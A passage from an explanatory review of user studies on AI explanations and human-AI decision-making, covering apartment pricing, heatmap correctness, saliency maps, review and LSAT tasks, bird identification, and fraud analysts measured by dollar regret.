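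The version of the paper published in 2021 connects this to an old example from decision research, the "broken leg problem". A formula may predict very well how often someone goes to the cinema each week, but it makes sense to ignore it after learning that the person has just broken a leg. Similarly, participants with the clear two-feature model could see that the formula left out bedrooms and that the apartment had only one. This gave them a good reason to override the prediction, and on average they used it less than people who saw no formula.

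Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people's guesses about the model's output stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. Those with the clear two-feature model had guessed high because they could work out the inflated price. Those with black-box models had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. These lower guesses were worse predictions of the model's output but better starting points for people's own estimates.

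If anchoring played a part, the prediction task interfered with the decision that followed, which is a drawback of having the same people do both. But anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation, since the fourth experiment omitted the guess and the clear model still did harm.

The other suggested cause is information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights may not notice that an apartment is unusual. In the fourth experiment, half the participants saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, people with a clear model did as well on the three-bathroom apartment as those with a black box. On a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations and was no longer significant (p = .10).

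This fits the overload account, but it also fits others, because telling people exactly what was wrong should help whatever the reason they had missed it. For instance, a visible formula might make a price seem justified, and people who had noticed the bathrooms might still have accepted it. The researchers did not measure what people looked at or noticed, so they could not tell whether people were distracted or persuaded.

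In the third experiment, the harm disappeared even though people saw no message. They had already priced every apartment themselves, so they had presumably looked at the bathrooms before they saw a formula. The screen also reminded them of their own first estimate instead of their guess about the model's output.

In a pilot for that experiment, people gave their own price for each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the prediction than the other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments and were using them in their own pricing. This is useful on ordinary apartments, but a person who prices apartments the way the model does will tend to make the same mistakes, and so will be worse at catching them.

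These results come from lay people using one linear regression in one neighbourhood, a very different setting from the language models that researchers now use in simulation tests. The three-bathroom apartments were made up and had no sale price, so the judgment that the model's figure was too high rests on common sense and on the lower estimates of people without a model. The researchers note that people may also have found the two-feature model too crude to trust. Still, the experiments show that people's ability to simulate a model can improve greatly without any improvement in their decisions, even when the same people do both tasks within minutes.

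### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

A study can also stop before testing people and only compute a score for the explanation. One of the most common scores, correctness (also called faithfulness or fidelity), estimates how accurately an explanation identifies the parts of the input that drove the output. Developers usually assume that more correct explanations help people understand the model better. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with image explanations that found no clear link between such scores and how well people predicted the model's output, and a negative link on some datasets. But the methods in that experiment also produced explanations that looked different from each other, so it could not isolate the effect of correctness.

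To isolate it, Baer and colleagues made explanations with a known amount of error. They built each graph from a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) over 30 of its 200 points. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed where to look, but not whether the answer was A or B. One group saw only fully correct heatmaps, which highlighted the stretch with the added peak or valley. For each of the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that it always overlapped that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

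| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Standard deviation | People who named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. It did not fall meaningfully between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more between those two levels. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which heatmaps stop being useful.

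Some of that flattening was bound to happen, because a group that scores 54% is already close to guessing. Before that, scores fell by similar amounts, 6.6 points as correctness went from 100% to 85% and 8.1 points as it went from 85% to 70%. Only the second drop is statistically significant, and the plausible range for the first runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A steady decline that stops when people are guessing would fit these averages about as well as a threshold.

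The individual scores show that making the heatmaps less correct mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. The standard deviations in those two groups are close to the 11 points that coin tossing would produce over 20 trials, so nearly everyone in them was probably guessing. Fully correct heatmaps would do well on a test of correctness, but more than half of the people who used them fell short of 80%, and most of those people probably did not understand what the AI was doing.

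Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two named nothing. Some of the nine may have known the pattern but struggled to put it into words, and others may have learned which shapes go with which label without forming a correct idea of the rule. When the heatmaps were 85% correct, 17 people named the true pattern, but only eight of them predicted at least 80% of the answers. A good simulation score is therefore weak evidence that a person could say what the model relies on, which they would need to do to dispute its output.

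The simulated AI was always right in this experiment, so predicting its answer and finding the true answer were the same task. That made the measurement clean, but the results only show how computed scores compare with people's ability to predict the AI's answers, not whether people would catch a wrong one. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as a minimum requirement for a useful explanation and do not claim it guarantees good decisions. They also had no group without heatmaps, so they could not tell whether the poor heatmaps misled people or were just useless.

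### Three saliency maps and three verdicts

Kares and colleagues used a real image classifier, the older standard network ResNet50, to compare three kinds of saliency map, which are feature attributions drawn on top of a picture. Grad-CAM colours broad regions by importance, Guided Backpropagation traces mostly edges, and LIME cuts out separate sections of the image. Each of 166 graduates in computing fields saw one kind of map.

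In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures of one type of object with their maps and estimated how often the classifier gets that type right. They then judged which of six more pictures it would classify correctly. These tasks are close to forward simulation, but participants predicted whether the classifier would be right rather than which label it would give. The researchers also calculated seven commonly used scores for the same maps.

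| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the map, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the map, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed scores on which it came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Ratings did not distinguish the three methods. Guided Backpropagation did best on the computed scores, but Grad-CAM did best when people used the maps. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had registered a prediction that Guided Backpropagation would also do best with users, reasoning that people see edges more readily than surfaces.

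The differences between methods are small, and on single pictures Grad-CAM's advantage over Guided Backpropagation was not significant. The disagreement is also milder than the reversal in the food study, because the ratings showed no difference rather than favouring the wrong map. The ratings alone gave no basis for choosing a map, but choosing by the computed scores alone would have left people about two points worse at estimating accuracy.

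Kares and colleagues then checked whether, within each method, people estimated accuracy better in rounds where the maps had better scores. Of 21 such tests, 12 were significant, and in seven of those, better scores accompanied worse estimates. For both Guided Backpropagation and LIME, for example, people made larger errors when the maps were more concise by one measure. These tests call for some caution because everyone saw the same 12 types of object, so each test rests on only 12 different values of a score. Anything else that made some objects harder than others could have produced the pattern, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between objects.

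Like Baer and colleagues, Kares and colleagues had no group without an explanation, so even the best of the three maps may have been of little use. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on saliency maps, gives some reason to suspect this, because people did worse with the maps in most of the studies that compared them with simply showing the AI's confidence.

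### Ratings and what people can predict

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) quotes a review finding that a large portion of the literature judges explanations by asking users, in questionnaires and interviews, how satisfied they are. Kares and colleagues compared average ratings between methods in the saliency study, and Baer and colleagues, in the heatmap experiment, also calculated whether people who gave higher ratings predicted the model's output better.

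Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements, such as that they understood how the AI worked and that the explanations were complete. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with how well people predicted the AI (0.24 at most, averaged over the four groups). Of the participants shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood the AI, as did 37% of those shown heatmaps that were 55% correct, although that group predicted the AI barely better than chance.

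The link between ratings and accuracy depended on the quality of the explanation. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other three groups, most were close to zero. Even with fully correct heatmaps, ratings tracked accuracy only among people who predicted well. Among those who scored below 80%, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10, so they could not tell from their own sense of understanding that they were predicting poorly.

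The absence of a correlation in the groups with 70% and 55% correct heatmaps means little, though. If nearly everyone is guessing, the differences in their scores are mostly luck, and no rating could track them. The group with 85% correct heatmaps is a better test because some of its members had learned to predict the AI and others had not. Their ratings were still nearly unrelated to accuracy, apart from a correlation of 0.25 for helpfulness. With about 50 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, and Baer and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The hypothesis that ratings are informative only for correct explanations is reasonable but should be tested on a larger sample.

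If this finding holds up, users and researchers would not know whether to believe ratings outside a simulated task, because they would not know exactly how correct the explanations are. Critics of rating-based evaluation often cite *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) alongside the food study for the related point that people are poor judges of an explanation's value.

In the first apartment experiment, people reported 0.25 points more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the predictions of the clear two-feature model than in those of the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally closely. This difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment (p = .30), although the design was nearly identical and people with the clear model were again far better at predicting its output.

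## Review and exam questions with an AI as accurate as its users

In the food and apartment experiments, people with an AI's help did better than people alone but no better than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that other researchers kept getting the same result. They designed an experiment in which people had a fair chance of outperforming the AI, then tested whether explanations helped them do it.

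### Earlier studies in which the AI did better alone

Bansal and colleagues collected eight recent studies of people who used an AI that explained its recommendations. When a paper reported several experiments, they took the one in which people and the AI were closest in ability. The table shows the seven studies with figures. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how far people with the AI moved from the human score towards the AI's score.

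| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Guessing a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Predicting loan defaults (score scaled from 0 to 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.682 | 68% |
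| Predicting low oxygen during surgery (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Judging the fat in a plate of food | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Pricing apartments (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

The eighth study used a quiz game, and its researchers reported only that the AI outperformed top trivia players. In the studies above, people did better with the AI than alone, but the AI alone always did best. Bansal and colleagues found one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but it did not compare explanations with anything simpler, such as showing the title.

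These results make it hard to tell what the explanations did, since accuracy can rise merely because people agree more often with a good AI. If people get 51% of cases right and the AI gets 87%, copying its answer raises their chance of being right by 36 points on average. Indiscriminate copying doesn't improve accuracy on average when people and the AI are equally accurate.

### Why a much stronger AI leaves little room

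A person can improve on the AI only in cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. If the two always knew whose answer to use, they would reach

best possible team accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right

People working with an 87% accurate AI can improve on its accuracy by at most 13 points, and they can't improve on it if they also fail on every case the AI gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this overlap in errors is more likely when the AI is much more accurate than the people.

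People also have to work out which recommendations to reject. An 87% accurate AI gives 6.7 right recommendations for every wrong one, so on questions with two options, people must be 6.7 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one to match the AI's accuracy. People who score 51% on a task where guessing would score 50% have almost no basis for telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

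Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculated how much a person could gain if the AI also showed its confidence. Their ideal person accepts the AI's answer when its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are, and otherwise decides alone. Let h be the person's accuracy and p the AI's. Let d measure how far apart the AI's confidence scores are when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations. The accuracy of the person with the AI is then

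h × [p × Φ(r) + (1 − p) × Φ(r + d)] + p × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(p)]/d − d/2, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the person sets aside, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that they set aside. The first part of the formula covers the cases the person decides alone, and the second covers the right answers they accept from the AI.

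Suppose d is 0.95, meaning the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time. In the first study in the table, where h is 0.511 and p is 0.87, the ideal person would decide alone on fewer than 2% of cases and reach 87.1%, a gain of 0.1 points over the AI. If h were 0.82 and p were 0.84, they would decide alone on about a third of cases and reach 88.2%, a gain of 4 points. The formula treats the person as equally accurate on every case, so the gain would be smaller if people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

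Bansal and colleagues accept that people and an AI can achieve complementary performance even when one is more accurate than the other, for instance if their mistakes are unrelated. But they reason that if explanations add nothing when the two are equally accurate, complementary performance will be even harder to show when they are not. This is plausible for explanations that point to evidence people could have judged for themselves, but less convincing for explanations that give people facts or arguments they lack, which might help most on tasks people do badly alone.

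### Making people and the AI equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues first measured how well 150 crowdworkers did without help. The workers correctly classified 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews as positive or negative, and correctly answered 67% of questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The LSAT questions tested logical reasoning and had four answer choices each.

The researchers then chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which their AI was 84% accurate, and 20 LSAT questions on which it was 65% accurate. They kept only reviews with a clear correct answer. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained further for each task. It is far weaker than current models.

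The experiment had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, and others, in the confidence baseline, saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The rest saw both, plus one of three kinds of explanation. Top-one explanations supported only the AI's answer. Top-two explanations also supported its second choice, so a reader of a mostly positive review would see the most negative words as well. Adaptive explanations included the case for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was below its median, which was about 89% for both kinds of review.

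For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had contributed most to the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues chose LIME with RoBERTa partly because human judges had consistently ranked that combination highest in an earlier comparison. They also tested adaptive "expert" explanations, in which one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase for each side.

No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers adapted explanations from a test preparation book. Because the book explained only the correct answers, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong answer. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants therefore read an argument that a person had written to make that answer sound right.

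Participants saw the AI's advice before answering and found out after each question whether they were right, so they could learn when to distrust it. For reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they exceeded 90% accuracy or a dollar if they exceeded 95%. The AI was 84% accurate, so they could not earn either bonus by always copying it. The LSAT payments encouraged independent thought less, because one bonus required only 50% accuracy, which participants could reach by copying the AI.

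### Better than the AI, with or without explanations

Working alone, people classified 82% of the beer reviews correctly. They reached 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw top-one explanations (p = .24). Bansal and colleagues found that people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, in every condition and on all three tasks. Showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence raised their accuracy by 2.2% for book reviews and 20.1% for LSAT questions. Adding explanations of any type did not significantly improve accuracy further in any task.

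The beer result is precise enough to rule out a large benefit. Given the spread of scores and the number of participants, top-one explanations probably did no more than lower accuracy by 2.5 points or raise it by about half a point. But everyone read the same 50 reviews, so this range does not account for how the result might differ with other reviews.

People could already learn much of what they needed from the AI's confidence. The AI correctly classified 24 of the 25 beer reviews in the high-confidence half, but only 18 of the other 25. Someone who copied it on the high-confidence half and classified the rest with 82% accuracy would score (24 + 0.82 × 25)/50 = 89%, the same as people with the confidence baseline. Some participants described using a rule like this. Of the 90 people who mentioned confidence in written comments, 27% named a level below which they distrusted the AI, averaging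 83% for beer reviews.

To improve on this rule, an explanation would have to reveal the AI's one confident mistake or help people classify the reviews it was unsure about. Bansal and colleagues give the difficulty of each as a possible reason why the adaptive explanations failed. As intended, these explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but people also needed to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's.

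### The exception in book reviews

When the AI was wrong, people with top-one explanations did worse than people with the confidence baseline on beer reviews and LSAT questions, but 5% better on book reviews. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of reviews, so the gain on book reviews means the average participant corrected only about 0.4 more mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious, since most people working alone got those reviews right. After catching a few of these mistakes, participants may have stopped trusting the AI, however persuasive its explanations were. In the sample of comments the researchers analysed, 30% of people who read book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

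Elsewhere in the paper, Bansal and colleagues say that the AI's advice helped less on book reviews because its errors overlapped with people's errors much more there than in the other tasks. This is hard to reconcile with most people correctly judging the reviews the AI got wrong. Since there were only eight such reviews, the exception may reflect which reviews they happened to choose.

### Higher ratings without higher accuracy

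After the task, participants reported whether the AI's assistance had helped them. Bansal and colleagues found that expert adaptive explanations made participants more likely to call the assistance useful.

| | Called the AI useful: confidence baseline | Called the AI useful: expert adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| LSAT questions | 45% | 63% |

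The average gap is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if each group had 100 people. The researchers did not plan this analysis or test it for significance. They also singled out the condition with the highest ratings for most tasks, which tends to exaggerate the gap. But the gap went in the same direction in all three tasks, and accuracy did not rise in any of them.

People also preferred expert explanations to LIME's. For beer reviews, 53% of people given expert adaptive explanations called them useful, compared with 38% of people given LIME's version. For book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sources in either task. A designer who relied on the ratings would have paid experts to write explanations that did not detectably improve decisions over LIME's.

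The participants may still have been partly right that the explanations helped, in a way that accuracy does not measure. Of those who mentioned using explanations, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster, but Bansal and colleagues did not compare speeds.

### How far the result extends

All three tasks required only common sense. Participants could read a review in about 17 seconds, so they could quickly check the AI's answer, and the highlights only marked words they could easily read anyway. This might explain why the highlights added so little. The LSAT questions are a better test of explanations because they are harder and the explanations contained arguments that were not in the question, yet these explanations did not help either.

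The participants were crowdworkers, and Bansal and colleagues say their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis. Experts could use an explanation differently because they know what ought to matter in a case. For example, Bansal and colleagues mention doctors who saw that a model treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia, and recognised that it had learned a misleading pattern. The study also tested only two explanation formats, highlighted words and short written arguments.

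Showing the AI's advice first may also have hidden a benefit. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design risked anchoring and made it almost impossible to think about a review independently. They suggest having people answer first, or showing the AI's explanation only when the AI disagrees with the person's answer, but note that waiting for people to answer could cancel any gain in speed.

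The researchers also judged teams only by accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a paper on parole decisions, objects that this risks encouraging unfair decisions, because accuracy and fairness can conflict. Bansal and colleagues had already asked other researchers to extend the idea of complementary performance beyond accuracy. Their finding that explanations did not make decisions more accurate leaves open whether explanations could make them fairer or faster.

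Later writers have sometimes claimed more than the study supports. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites it, among others, for the claim that neither confidence scores nor feature-based explanations reliably help people judge when to trust an AI. Bansal and colleagues had no condition that showed the AI's recommendation without its confidence, so they could not measure what the scores contributed. But every group that saw the scores, with or without explanations, achieved complementary performance.

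### Pictures of birds and an AI that was right 58% of the time

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, also matched the AI's accuracy to that of its users, but had people answer before seeing its suggestion. Their 274 participants, mostly psychology students and crowdworkers, identified the species in 12 pictures of birds with the help of reference photos. They could change each answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the 12 pictures, or 58%.

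One group saw no explanation. A second saw the picture with its most influential areas marked by SHAP, and a third saw two similar pictures from the AI's training data. The last group saw the similar pictures with SHAP markings.

| | No explanation | Marked areas | Similar pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Final answer correct | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
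| Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 41% | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 89% | 84% | 79% | 73% |

Every group ended up more accurate than both the AI and its own first answers. The group without explanations had the highest final accuracy, though the differences were small. With about 70 people per group, the study could not rule out a benefit of several points from an explanation, so it is much weaker evidence of no effect than the beer review results.

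The complementary performance came partly from averaging over stronger and weaker participants. Casolin and colleagues split participants by whether their first answers were less accurate than the AI. The weaker group improved with the AI's help but did not significantly outperform it. The stronger group outperformed the AI but mostly did not improve on its own first answers. Only stronger participants who saw no explanations both outperformed the AI and improved on their first answers, and the evidence for their improvement was weak.

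This is less of a concern for the beer reviews. Scores with the confidence baseline averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so if the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, about five in six people outperformed the 84% accurate AI. Those participants had not classified the same reviews without help, though, so nobody knows how many of them did better than they would have alone.

Similar pictures made people more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. People who saw them, with or without markings, were significantly less likely to keep a correct answer than people who saw no explanation. This agrees with what Cau and colleagues found for handwritten digits and reviews, but not with the food study, where example images protected people better than ingredient lists did.

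Casolin and colleagues then gave the same people a forward simulation task, in which they predicted the AI's answers on four new pictures. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw similar pictures as the explanation predicted the AI's answer 34 points better than people who saw only marked areas, with a margin of error of 21 points. The explanations that did best on this proxy task had also led people to abandon more of their own correct answers.

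The prediction result is fragile because there was only one picture for each combination of right or wrong answer and high or low quality. The task may also have favoured similar pictures for a trivial reason, since two photos of the species the AI chose practically give away its answer. Casolin and colleagues themselves question whether people who could tell what the AI had predicted also knew why.

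### LSAT questions with a newer model

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reused the expert LSAT explanations from the 2021 experiment with a much stronger model, ChatGPT-5. The researchers had it answer LSAT questions and chose ten, of which it got six right. They then randomly assigned 80 science and engineering students to four conditions.

| | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
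|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were 24 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer, and they were the only group to outperform the AI's 60%. Of this gain, 16 points came from following the AI more often when it was right and 8 from correcting it more often when it was wrong. These explanations also received the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, so ratings agreed with accuracy here. In the 2021 experiment, explanations of LSAT questions did not improve on the confidence baseline.

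The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on each of the four options and how it related to the question, so its explanations could give readers reasons to doubt its own choice. Bansal and colleagues had written the earlier explanations to support particular answers.

The confidence information was also worse. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, whereas the 2021 researchers had adjusted RoBERTa's scores for reviews to reflect how often it was right. Li and Steyvers predicted that confidence helps only when it separates right answers from wrong ones, and confirmed in an experiment with 110 people that better separation leads to better decisions. Explanations may help more when the AI's confidence doesn't separate them well.

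The size of the gain is uncertain because each condition had only 20 students. No group worked without the AI, so the result cannot establish complementary performance. The paper also reports the same test statistic (22.30) for overall accuracy and for error correction. Two different measures would hardly ever produce identical values, so one is probably a copying mistake.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and more than 420 lay people on questions about science, factual claims, long texts and deception. The study did not match the AI's accuracy to people's. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of a few people. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which gives an idea of how much room people have to improve on newer models. If their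 mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 15.5% (0.311 × 0.499), so people tended to fail on the same questions as the AI.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. This is close to the top-two condition from 2021. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in the 122 tested. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second gain was not significant. They tended to fix on the first answer shown, even when the second was correct.

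## Fraud analysts reviewing real transactions

Crowdworkers and students made most of the decisions in the experiments so far, so it was unclear whether professionals would benefit more from explanations. Two studies tested this with the same three fraud analysts, who reviewed real purchases from the same online retailer and saw the same three kinds of feature attribution. Explanations did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions over a risk score alone in either study. The studies had conflicting results on whether the score itself helped, and they differed in how much fraud the analysts saw and how the researchers measured decision quality.

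### The analysts' job and the two designs

The retailer's fraud model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It gave each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved purchases that scored below 500 and declined those above 617. Analysts reviewed the ones in between, along with a few that the retailer's own rules flagged, so they mostly saw cases the model was unsure about. For each purchase they could check the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the history of the card or account.

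The experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) had three stages. Analysts first reviewed 200 purchases using only the purchase data, then another 200 with the model's score as well. In the third stage they also saw explanations, reviewing 300 purchases with each method. The methods were LIME and two that work only on models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP). The researchers selected the purchases so that about half were fraudulent, and analysts could only approve or decline them.

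Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes that brought it closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept the real share of fraud among reviewed purchases, 15%, and let analysts escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases that the analysts had not seen before. The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of the money lost through wrong decisions, and they added two conditions with placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain nothing useful.

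### Results with half the purchases fraudulent

| 2021 study | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good sales blocked | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

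Seeing the model's score made analysts about 15 seconds faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. Their accuracy was then barely better than if they had approved every transaction. The drop in accuracy was significant only at the study's lenient 10% level (p = .08). With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but still lower than without the model.

Some of the 11-point drop in accuracy came from a higher share of fraud among the second-stage purchases. The published percentages are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 purchases in the first stage and 104 among 196 in the second. Analysts were much better at approving good sales than at catching fraud, so the extra fraud lowered their accuracy. If half the purchases in each stage had been fraudulent, the same rates of catching fraud and blocking good sales would have given accuracies of 60.1% and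 52.7%, a gap of 7.4 points. The gains from adding explanations to the score would also shrink, to between 3.7 and 6.8 points.

Amarasinghe and colleagues mistakenly write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to explanations. Jesus and colleagues state in their results, and again in the notes to their results table, that the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Their abstract may have caused the confusion, because it lists the improvement as a highlight without mentioning significance. The only significant difference in accuracy they report is the drop when analysts first saw the score.

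The 2021 study could easily have missed a real benefit. Jesus and colleagues chose the number of purchases to give a 90% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, far more than the explanations seem to have added. The explanations may therefore have helped a little or not at all.

Analysts also rated TreeInterpreter's explanations most favourably, and rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster. These ratings partly matched their actual speed. Analysts were significantly slower with LIME than with TreeInterpreter, but not significantly slower than with TreeSHAP. Jesus and colleagues suspect that analysts disliked LIME because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. The ratings matched accuracy less well. Accuracy was 2 points higher with LIME than with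 TreeInterpreter, though the difference was not significant.

### Counting the money lost

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally. But a retailer usually loses more when a fraudulent purchase gets through than when an analyst blocks a legitimate one, because the blocked customer may pay with another card. A mistake on a $1,000 purchase also matters more than one on a $10 purchase.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

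regret = 1 − (realized revenue ÷ possible revenue)

A legitimate sale of value v is worth (1 + λ) × v to the retailer, where λ × v is the value of the customer's future purchases. Blocking it costs (β + δλ) × v, where β is the chance of losing the sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer for good. Approving a fraudulent sale changes revenue by α × v, where α is negative because the retailer loses the item, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking a fraudulent sale leaves revenue unchanged.

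In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, a longer version of the same paper, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) explain how they chose the values. Customers came back an average of 2.3 times in a year, so the researchers set λ at 3 to cover several years. They set β at 0.5 because the data did not show how often a blocked customer tried again. After talking to the analysts, they set δ at 0.1 and α at −3.

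With these values, a good sale of $100 is worth $400, blocking it costs 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80, and missing a $100 fraud costs $300. If an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each and 15 are fraudulent, the possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000.

| | Approve everything | Catch 10 frauds but block 20 good sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of missed frauds | 15 × $300 = $4,500 | 5 × $300 = $1,500 |
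| Cost of blocked good sales | $0 | 20 × $80 = $1,600 |
| Total lost | $4,500 | $3,100 |
| Regret | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 75% |

The analyst who approves everything is 10 points more accurate but loses $1,400 more. To keep regret low, analysts should decline a purchase whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.8/(0.8 + 3), or 21%. To maximise accuracy, they should decline only when it is above 50%.

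In both versions of the paper, the printed formula for regret adds α for each missed fraud when it should subtract it. Since α is −3, every missed fraud would reduce regret. Approving everything in the example would then give a regret of −13.2%, which is lower than the regret for making no mistakes.

The results themselves seem to use the right sign. With the score alone, analysts blocked 12% of good sales and missed 50.7% of frauds. If all purchases had the same value and 15% were fraudulent, regret would be

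(0.85 × 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.507 × 3) ÷ (0.85 × 4) = 9.1%

This is close to the published 8.9%, whereas the printed formula would give −4.3%.

### Results at the real fraud rate

The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Follow-up study | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good sales blocked | Escalated | Seconds per purchase | Seconds without escalation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
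| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 43.8 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38.1 |
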